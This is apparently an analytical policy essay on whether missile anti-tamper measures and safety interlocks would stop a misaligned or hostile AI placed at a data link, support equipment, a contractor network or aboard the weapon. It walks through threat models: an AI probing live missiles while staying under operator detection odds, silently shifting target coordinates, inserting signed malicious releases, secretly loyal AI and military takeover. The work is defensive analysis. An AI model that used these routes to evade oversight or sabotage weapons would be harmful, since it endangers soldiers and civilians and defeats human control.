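Official descriptions leave some room for using anti-tamper this way. The executive agent's mission includes an aim to "stop the alteration of system capabilities", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *DoD Anti-Taper Executive Agent* (2024). NIST's description of anti-tamper technology, reproduced in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), covers modification and substitution as well as reverse engineering. But a budget summary from HigherGov describes the military program as focused particularly on weapons no longer under US control.

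### Four places an AI could be

- **Data link.** The AI is outside the weapon. It can only send radio messages, such as a false instruction to change course, and observe how the weapon reacts.
- **Support equipment.** The AI runs on a depot computer that loads the missile's software, or on a planning computer that prepares its target data.
- **Contractor.** The AI is on the network where the manufacturer writes, compiles and signs the missile's software.
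- **Aboard.** The AI is part of the approved mission software, for example a program that picks one target out of several aircraft.

The ratings assume that each measure works as designed, which flaws like Starbleed show is not always true.

| Measure | Data link | Support equipment | Contractor | Aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers | No effect, because a message doesn't open the case | No effect, because the equipment uses an approved connection | No effect, because the files are outside the weapon | No effect on an AI already inside the seal; could be turned against the owner by hindering inspection |
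| Encrypted storage | Slows, because the AI has no copy to study | Slows, unless the equipment holds a readable copy or the key | No effect, because the contractor has the source text | No effect on running software; slows study of components with separate keys |
| Obfuscation | No effect until the AI gets a copy, then slows | Slows study of any readable copy | No effect on the source text; could be turned against the owner by hiding a change from inspectors | Slows study of other components; could be turned against the owner by hindering inspection |
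| Secure boot | Blocks lasting software changes, but not harmful messages | Blocks unsigned software, but not false target data | Could be turned against the owner, because missiles accept whatever the signing system signs | Blocks lasting changes to signed files, but starts the AI itself |
| Attestation | No effect on messages the missile accepts | Slows if a separate computer checks the report; could be turned against the owner if the AI controls that computer | Could be turned against the owner by reporting an altered release as approved | No effect, because the AI is approved software |
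| Tamper response | No effect, unless a message can trigger it and disable the missile | Could be turned against the owner through maintenance commands | Could be turned against the owner through a change to its software | Could be turned against the owner if the AI can reach the trigger |

Secure boot is the only measure in the table that blocks anything outright, and it blocks only changes to stored software. Neither physical barriers nor the tamper response stops an AI in any of the four positions. The tamper response also gives the AI a possible way to disable the weapon, unless only sensors inside the sealed housing can trigger it.

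### The case for relying on anti-tamper

An AI is much more dangerous if it can practice an attack. With a readable copy of the missile's software, it could test thousands of messages on a simulated missile without anyone noticing. Encrypted storage and a sealed chip keep it from getting that copy, so it has to experiment on real missiles.

Suppose an AI needs 300 attempts to find a message that makes the seeker fail, and each attempt on a live missile has a 1 percent chance of alerting the operators. Its chance of finishing unnoticed is only about 5 percent:

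0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of alerting the operators, the AI's chance of finishing unnoticed rises to 74 percent. That figure may be closer to reality, because operators in GAO's 2018 audit often missed even obvious intrusions. Encryption therefore protects a weapon much better when somebody is monitoring it competently.

Keys held in hardware limit how far a successful intrusion spreads. An AI that takes control of a missile's processor may be able to make the chip that holds the key decrypt data, but it can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. If each of 1,000 missiles has its own key, the AI has to reach every missile to decrypt the data on all of them.

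The protection this gives depends on the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that protected areas within conventional processors "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". It proposes storing AI models in a separate device that has no general-purpose software and accepts very few commands. By the same reasoning, a missile's keys would be safer in a separate chip than in a protected area of its main processor.

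Secure boot makes many intrusions temporary, because a restart removes any change to working memory. An intrusion into an air-to-air missile in flight can last a few minutes at most, but one into a ground radar can last weeks if the radar runs that long between restarts.

These obstacles are serious for an AI that has only a data link, which is a good reason to keep anti-tamper protection even on a weapon that is unlikely to be captured.

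### Readable software and open connections

The case is weaker if the AI can get the software somewhere else, or can do harm without it.

Engineers can extend tamper protection to every place where decrypted software is readable while it runs, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends for confidential data in AI chips. This helps against probes and needles, but an AI that gets in through a flaw in the running software may be able to read the decrypted program from memory regardless of the enclosure around the chip.

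A weapon also has to accept some messages to be useful. Suppose an AI on a planning computer changes the latitude in a ground-attack missile's target data by 0.01 degrees. The missile would aim about 1.1 kilometers from the intended point. Its software would be unaltered, its attestation report would be correct, and no tamper sensor would trigger.

The planners could sign the target data as well, which would stop anyone from changing it later. But if the AI changed the data before they signed it, the signature would still be valid. Target locations don't count as CPI, so the anti-tamper rules give a program no reason to look for this problem.

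### Aircraft data stolen from contractors

An attacker can also get around a weapon's protection by stealing design files stored outside it. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, admitted that between October 2008 and March 2014 he conspired with two people in China to break into protected American networks, including Boeing computers in California. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* identifies the two as Chinese military officers. One of them sent Su lists of the files on a company's computers, and Su chose which to steal and translated some of the stolen files into Chinese. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

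The Register (2016) reports that the group stole data on 32 US projects. Investigators believed this included 220 megabytes on the F-22 fighter, and the group claimed to have 630,000 files on the C-17 transport aircraft, totaling 65 gigabytes. Su wrote in an email that the data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders".

The thieves didn't need an aircraft, so coatings and tamper sensors could not have slowed them. The published accounts don't show whether the files included flight software or how much China learned from them. Su was trying to sell the data, so he had a reason to exaggerate its value.

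An AI could have done much of Su's work. A person who took one minute to judge each of 630,000 files would need 10,500 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Su avoided this by choosing from lists of files and folders, which requires knowing what to look for. An AI could read the files themselves, translate them and search for the few that explain how a seeker rejects decoys.

Stealing design files can help an intruder find a flaw in a weapon that is already in service, but it doesn't change the weapon. An AI would need access to the process that signs new releases to give every missile altered software that passes secure boot.

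### Malicious software with a valid signature

Intruders did this to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organizations manage their networks. According to GAO, Russia's foreign intelligence service began breaching the company's networks in September 2019. The intruders first inserted test code into Orion, then began adding hidden malicious code in February 2020.

SolarWinds then signed the malicious version with its own legitimate certificate, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the check confirmed who had signed the software but could not detect code the company hadn't intended to include. The public learned of the breach in December 2020, about ten months after the hidden code first went in.

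The intruders used only a small part of the access they had gained. According to BTW Media, there were fewer than 18,000 potential installations, and the intruders went further at nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organizations, roughly 0.6 percent of the total. An opponent who got malicious code into a missile might likewise leave it unused until a war.

A missile with secure boot would start a release like this one. The release would also pass the depot's attestation check, because the depot would take its reference value from that same release. Obfuscation could make matters worse, because testers would have trouble reading the finished binary.

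Weapons get new releases less often than office software, and testers may spend months on each one, which gives them more chances to notice an unwanted change. But according to CISA, the malicious code in Orion stopped running if it detected an environment used for analysis. In the same way, malicious code in a missile could behave normally throughout a test.

### An AI aboard the weapon

An AI that is part of the mission software has already passed the signature check. Secure boot and attestation can still confirm that the AI in the missile is the version that testers approved, but they can't confirm that it learned the right goal.

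*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still went right. A digital signature on the agent's file would still have been valid, because the file had not changed.

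Researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It can arise in training without any intruder. For example, a weapon's targeting program might learn to recognize the background behind the enemy aircraft in its training images instead of the aircraft, and testers using similar images might not notice.

Encryption and seals would also hinder engineers trying to find out why the AI chose the wrong target. They would need an unsealed copy and records of what the missile's sensors detected.

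### What defense and AI safety writers propose

Within the US weapons establishment, three writers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, have come closest to addressing this question. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that an AI outside human control is a "blind spot" in security doctrine because defense planners have concentrated on human opponents. They doubt that modifying existing systems would be enough. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and they say it is unclear whether any credible modification would protect current systems against weaknesses that AI finds.

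They think it safer to prepare many different ways of striking back, so that one weakness can't disable them all, but acknowledge that this could start an arms race. They write about deterring attacks and don't discuss coatings, keys or signatures. Their point about time also applies to anti-tamper, because an AI might learn to exploit a flawed chip faster than a weapons program can replace it across a fleet.

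*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the AI as an insider. The paper notes that the Pentagon already runs AI models on classified networks, while many Pentagon rules on insider threats apply only to "a person" or "personnel". It recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that limit the harm if the model evades the tests and monitoring. The paper goes too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people, because an agency can record everything a model does and rerun it under identical conditions, which it can't do with an employee. But the paper is right that a model can have an insider's access, and its approach suits an AI on support equipment or at a contractor better than anti-tamper does.

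CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team gets the same access as a deployed model and looks for ways to cause harm without detection. A missile program could run such an exercise on its planning computer. The testers would try to get a false target past the staff without altering any software, which would test whether anyone checks the data independently.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI much more capable than any that existed when the paper was published. It describes how a small group might gain control of military systems, either by using AI to hack systems already in service or by building an AI with a secret loyalty that passes security tests and acts only after deployment. Anti-tamper could hinder the hacking, mainly through secure boot, but it would protect the secretly loyal AI just as it protects any other approved software. Forethought recommends that governments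 buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised product doesn't control everything.

*If you are worried about dangerous AI*, an undated blog post, argues that a capable AI could take over any weapon that people control through a network, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. It proposes a treaty banning such weapons. If that fails, it recommends that people at the site arm weapons by hand. This would protect against more than any signature check could, but it would be a serious military disadvantage, because forces use remote control partly to keep their own people away from danger.

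### Likelihood of access and authority to fire

Some of the four positions are more likely than others. An AI attacking through the data link would need a transmitter within range and a way past the link's encryption. For an AI to be aboard, the owner would have to install it. The small computer in a missile's seeker can't run the largest models, so such an AI is more likely to appear first on an aircraft or at a ground station.

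The contractor's network looks easier to reach. Su's partners got into a contractor's network more than a decade ago, and AI models have since broken into a simulated company network, although it had no active defenders. A contractor that used AI to write missile software would also give it access to part of the network without a break-in.

The military already uses AI for work close to the support-equipment position. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. This suggests that AI is more likely to be used where anti-tamper helps least, though it does not mean that Claude could change a missile's software or target data.

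Reaching a weapon also doesn't give an AI the authority to fire it. CNAS notes that AI systems used to support operational planning generally can't carry out decisions, but it expects growing pressure to relax such limits as the systems improve. RAND's study of extinction risk concluded that an AI could cause considerable devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

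AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader would hand nuclear launch decisions to an AI, because a democratic leader who proposed it would probably lose office and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control. The argument is persuasive for formal authority over nuclear weapons, but it applies less to conventional missiles, which many more people can fire.

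How well human approval works also depends on what the reviewer knows. One officer checking those 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. The number of reviewers isn't public, and a larger staff could have spent much longer on each target. But an officer who sees only the planning computer's display may approve a false target even with plenty of time.

An AI with no authority to fire a weapon could still keep it from firing without any officer's approval, for example by setting off its tamper response through a depot's maintenance computer.

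## Protecting safety interlocks from unwanted software changes

A missile's safety interlock is meant to stop it from arming too early, when it can explode next to the aircraft that launched it. The danger is an unauthorized change to the interlock, which could come from an intruder, a careless engineer or an AI that the contractor uses to write and maintain the code. Keeping the arming conditions secret matters less, because anyone could guess that a missile shouldn't arm beside its own aircraft, and an enemy who learned the exact distance would gain little.

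Encryption and obfuscation therefore do little to protect an interlock. Obfuscation can even help hide a bad change from reviewers. Delaying tampering is also less useful, because an interlock has to work for as long as the missile is in service.

### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is its main policy on weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. It requires designers to include appropriate safety features, "anti-tamper mechanisms" and cybersecurity. What is appropriate depends on the harm that could result if the weapon attacked something by mistake or an unauthorized person interfered with it. By that test, an interlock could need anti-tamper protection even if it isn't CPI.

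This use of anti-tamper is older than the Department of Defense's directive on anti-tamper. The department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already called for "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance" in case unauthorized people gained control of a weapon. But the 2023 version of *DoDD 3000.09* doesn't define an anti-tamper mechanism, so a program manager can't tell from it whether a signature check is enough.

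The directive would probably classify the invented air-to-air missile as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the pilot chooses the target and the missile homes in on it. The missile would have to meet the directive's design rules but would not need the review by senior officials that most fully autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding.

The directive calls for retesting after changes made since the first operational tests, to confirm that "critical safety features" still work as well as before. It also directs senior reviewers to check, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Making the interlock hard to change helps preserve the safety features but can make quick reprogramming harder.

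These rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents. A Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the existing review into law and require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the bill's passage as uncertain.

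Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use. An interlock could enforce that limit technically, but only if nobody could disable it without being detected.

### What the safety standard adds

For the details of safety engineering, the directive points to MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard from 2012. The standard grades software by the worst accident it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the hazard. A death counts as catastrophic, the highest severity. For a catastrophic accident, the standard requires the following work:

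| The software's control over the hazard | Level | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Full control, whether or not there is time for something else to step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Gives a command that an independent control must complete | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Gives a person information for a safety decision | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
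| None | 5 | No safety-specific work |

If a program skips the work for Level 1, the standard treats the result as a high risk, which a senior official has to accept formally.

The hypothetical missile's interlock is a few lines of code on a commercial processor, and nothing else stops the missile from arming, so the software is at Level 1. If engineers add an independent switch that must also close, the software drops to Level 2 and the standard no longer requires code analysis. This is reasonable for accidents, because two independent parts rarely fail together, but less so for sabotage, because an altered condition would be in the code that no longer has to be analyzed. The standard covers only unintentional harm, so engineers who follow it carefully may never consider who would want the interlock to fail.

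### Moving the interlock out of the main software

The strongest protection is a small separate circuit that reads its own motion sensor and controls the power needed to arm the warhead. The main processor can signal the circuit to arm the warhead but can't supply the power itself. If the circuit needs a program, the factory can store it in read-only memory. An AI could then rewrite every line of the mission software without changing the arming distance.

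Existing missiles already rely partly on mechanical safety interlocks. A US standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, calls for at least two independent safety features. Many fuzes have a mechanical part that blocks the explosive until the missile has accelerated as it would in a real launch, and a software update can't move that part.

The separation fails if the circuit gets its data from the main processor. Altered software could then falsely report that the missile had traveled far enough, and the unaltered interlock would let it arm.

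The main drawback is that a technician has to open the missile and replace the chip if the interlock itself has a fault. If that takes eight hours per missile, including resealing and testing, 20 technicians working ten hours a day would need 40 days for 1,000 missiles. A compromise that takes less work is memory that accepts new software only while a technician has a special connector plugged in. An intruder on a network can't plug in the connector, but could still plant a malicious file for the technician to load.

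### Requiring several keys and two builds

If the interlock can accept updates, somebody has to authorize them. With ordinary secure boot, whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can change the interlock's software. Engineers can instead require signatures from any three of five people, each with a separate key.

Suppose each of five keys has a 2 percent chance per year of being stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that an intruder gets at least three in one year is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. The advantage disappears if all five keys are on the same server.

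The three signers may also all approve the same mistake if they see only a summary written by the AI that made the change. At least one signer should work for a safety office that isn't responsible for the schedule. Requiring three signatures slows urgent fixes, and if the program loses three of the five keys, it can't update the interlock without replacing hardware.

The missile runs the compiled binary, not the source code that the signers may have read. The SolarWinds intruders inserted their code while the company's computers were compiling its software. Two teams can detect such a change by compiling the same source code on separate computers and comparing the binaries, which won't match if an intruder has altered only one computer's output.

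The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical binary. Engineers have to use identical compilers, remove time stamps and avoid obfuscation tools that randomize their output. They also have to keep the old compilers working for as long as the missile is in service. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since September 8, requires a verifiable record of how software was built. It mentions reproducible builds as a factor in judging third-party software.

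Comparing two builds of the same source code can't catch a bad line in it, because both builds will contain that line. Having two teams write the program separately might, but people tend to make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Two copies of the same AI model would probably make even more of the same mistakes.

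### Checking the version and recovering from a bad one

Before loading target data, the depot can use attestation to check which interlock version each missile is running. This catches missiles that missed an update or still have an older version with looser conditions. The list of approved versions should come from the signers, because an intruder who controls the depot's computer could alter a list stored there. The depot has to power up each missile to check it, and an outdated list could ground good missiles.

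Engineers can also keep a known-good copy of the interlock software in protected memory. If an update is damaged or fails its signature check, the missile starts that copy instead of becoming useless. The Department of War instruction's requirements for resilient software include this kind of recovery.

The spare copy needs its own protection because, if it has a dangerous flaw, an intruder could damage the current version to make the missile revert to the spare. A version counter would prevent this, but it would also block recovery. One solution is to let the spare copy run maintenance functions but never arm the missile. The missile is then safe and easy to repair, but a pilot can't use it until a technician reloads the current version.

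### What mathematical proof achieved on a helicopter

None of these measures shows that the interlock's code is correct. Engineers usually check this with tests, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers.

DARPA tried this on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, a red team could easily take it over. The engineers then rebuilt much of its software on seL4, a small operating system core that controls which memory and devices each program can use. Researchers had already proved that seL4's code matches its specification. seL4 let the engineers put less trusted software, such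 as the camera's, in compartments separate from the functions needed to fly.

In 2015 the red team got six weeks with the helicopter and started with access to one of the less important compartments. The team could not break out of that compartment or disrupt the flight.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed break-in, because the proof covers methods that the red team never tried. But it has limits:

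- **Scope.** The proof covered seL4, not everything on the helicopter. Software inside a compartment could still have flaws.
- **Assumptions.** The proof assumes that the processor works as described. It doesn't cover someone who opens the case and interferes with the chip.
- **Specification.** The proof shows that the code does what the specification says. If the specification has the wrong arming distance, the proven code will too.

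The original proof for about 8,700 lines of seL4 also took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. An interlock of a few dozen lines would take far less. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, which should reduce the effort further. This doesn't require trusting the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but people still have to read the specification.

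Adoption has been slow. In 2025 DARPA was still funding a program, PROVERS, to make these tools usable by engineers without special training, and was working with the military services to try them on existing systems. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public list of US weapons that run verified software, so outsiders can't tell how many do.

### Following one change from proposal to launch

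Suppose the invented missile arms only when it is at least 300 meters from the aircraft and at least two seconds have passed since the pilot fired. In a normal launch, it accelerates away at 200 meters per second squared, reaches 300 meters after about 1.7 seconds, and arms at two seconds, when it is 400 meters away.

Pilots report that the missile sometimes arms too late to hit close targets. The contractor asks an AI coding tool for a fix, and the tool proposes replacing "and" with "or", so that either condition is enough. In a normal launch the missile now arms at 300 meters, about a quarter of a second earlier, which appears to solve the pilots' problem. But if the motor fails to ignite and the missile stays on the wing, the timer still runs, and after two seconds the missile arms while attached to the aircraft.

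The Department of War instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A reviewer who asks what happens if the motor fails will reject this change. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that teams at a Navy weapons center in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors were in the code they accepted.

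The reviewer may also rely on tests that the AI wrote. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes how AI tools can now generate test suites and review code. If the tests cover only normal launches, the new version passes them all. If nobody has marked the arming code as safety-critical, the rule requiring human approval may not apply.

At the build stage, both teams compile the approved source and get the same binary, so comparing the binaries reveals no problem. A build that included a proof would fail, because the proof checker could no longer confirm that the missile never arms within 300 meters. But the proof might succeed if the AI had also changed the specification.

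Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* warns that code written by an AI agent has a different provenance from human code, and the instruction requires programs to record which AI models they used. If someone later discovers the error, the program can use that record to look for other changes by the same tool.

Three people sign the release because the review is complete and the binaries match. If a safety officer insisted on seeing a test with a failed motor, that would stop the release.

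The depot's equipment verifies the file's three signatures and loads it. The equipment could not load the file if the interlock were in read-only memory.

**Start-up.** Secure boot accepts the software, and attestation correctly reports an approved version.

At launch, only a separate safety feature could still prevent the accident. A mechanical block in the fuze would stay in place because the missile hasn't accelerated.

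The outcome is very different if an intruder tries to make the same change without approval:

| Stage | Change without approval | Change with valid approval |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The intruder bypasses it | Caught if a reviewer considers a failed motor |
| Build | Caught if the intruder has altered only one build | Gets through, unless a proof of the arming rule fails |
| Signing | Caught, unless the intruder has three keys or misleads three signers | Gets through, unless a signer asks for the missing test |
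| Loading | Caught if signatures are missing | Gets through, unless the memory is read-only |
| Start-up | Caught if signatures are missing | Gets through |
| Launch | A mechanical block can still prevent arming | A mechanical block can still prevent arming |

Good signature checks protect a program well against intruders, but if its reviewers are rushed, it is still poorly protected against bad changes from its own coding tool. Requiring one test with a failed motor would help more than adding signers, because the test would catch this error whether a person or an AI had made it.

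### Whether a locked interlock also locks in its defects

Critics can reasonably object that software always has defects, and that making an interlock hard to change also makes its defects hard to fix. A late fix can be deadly. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew as the battery ran, reaching a third of a second after about 100 hours. The Army had already corrected the software, but the new version didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

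But that error was in the software that tracked incoming missiles, which an interlock design would leave easy to update. Only the few lines of code that determine when the weapon may arm need the slow process. They are few enough to test thoroughly or prove correct, and the physical facts they depend on seldom change. Keeping the locked part very small is therefore the best answer to the objection.

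A program could also make the interlock easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, raising the arming distance from 300 meters to 400 might require one signature, while lowering it would require three. Crews could then get a quick correction if the missile turned out to arm too early. But an intruder with one key could raise the distance until the missile never armed, so the design would also need an upper limit.

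The objection is harder to answer for a weapon that uses AI to choose its own targets. A few permanent lines of code can't reliably tell a tank from a bus, and targeting software will need frequent updates. An interlock can still enforce simpler limits. The 2023 directive requires such weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop or get an operator's input. A separate circuit with its own clock and position sensor could cut off the power to arm outside those limits, no matter how the targeting software had changed, but it couldn't prevent the weapon from choosing the wrong target within them.
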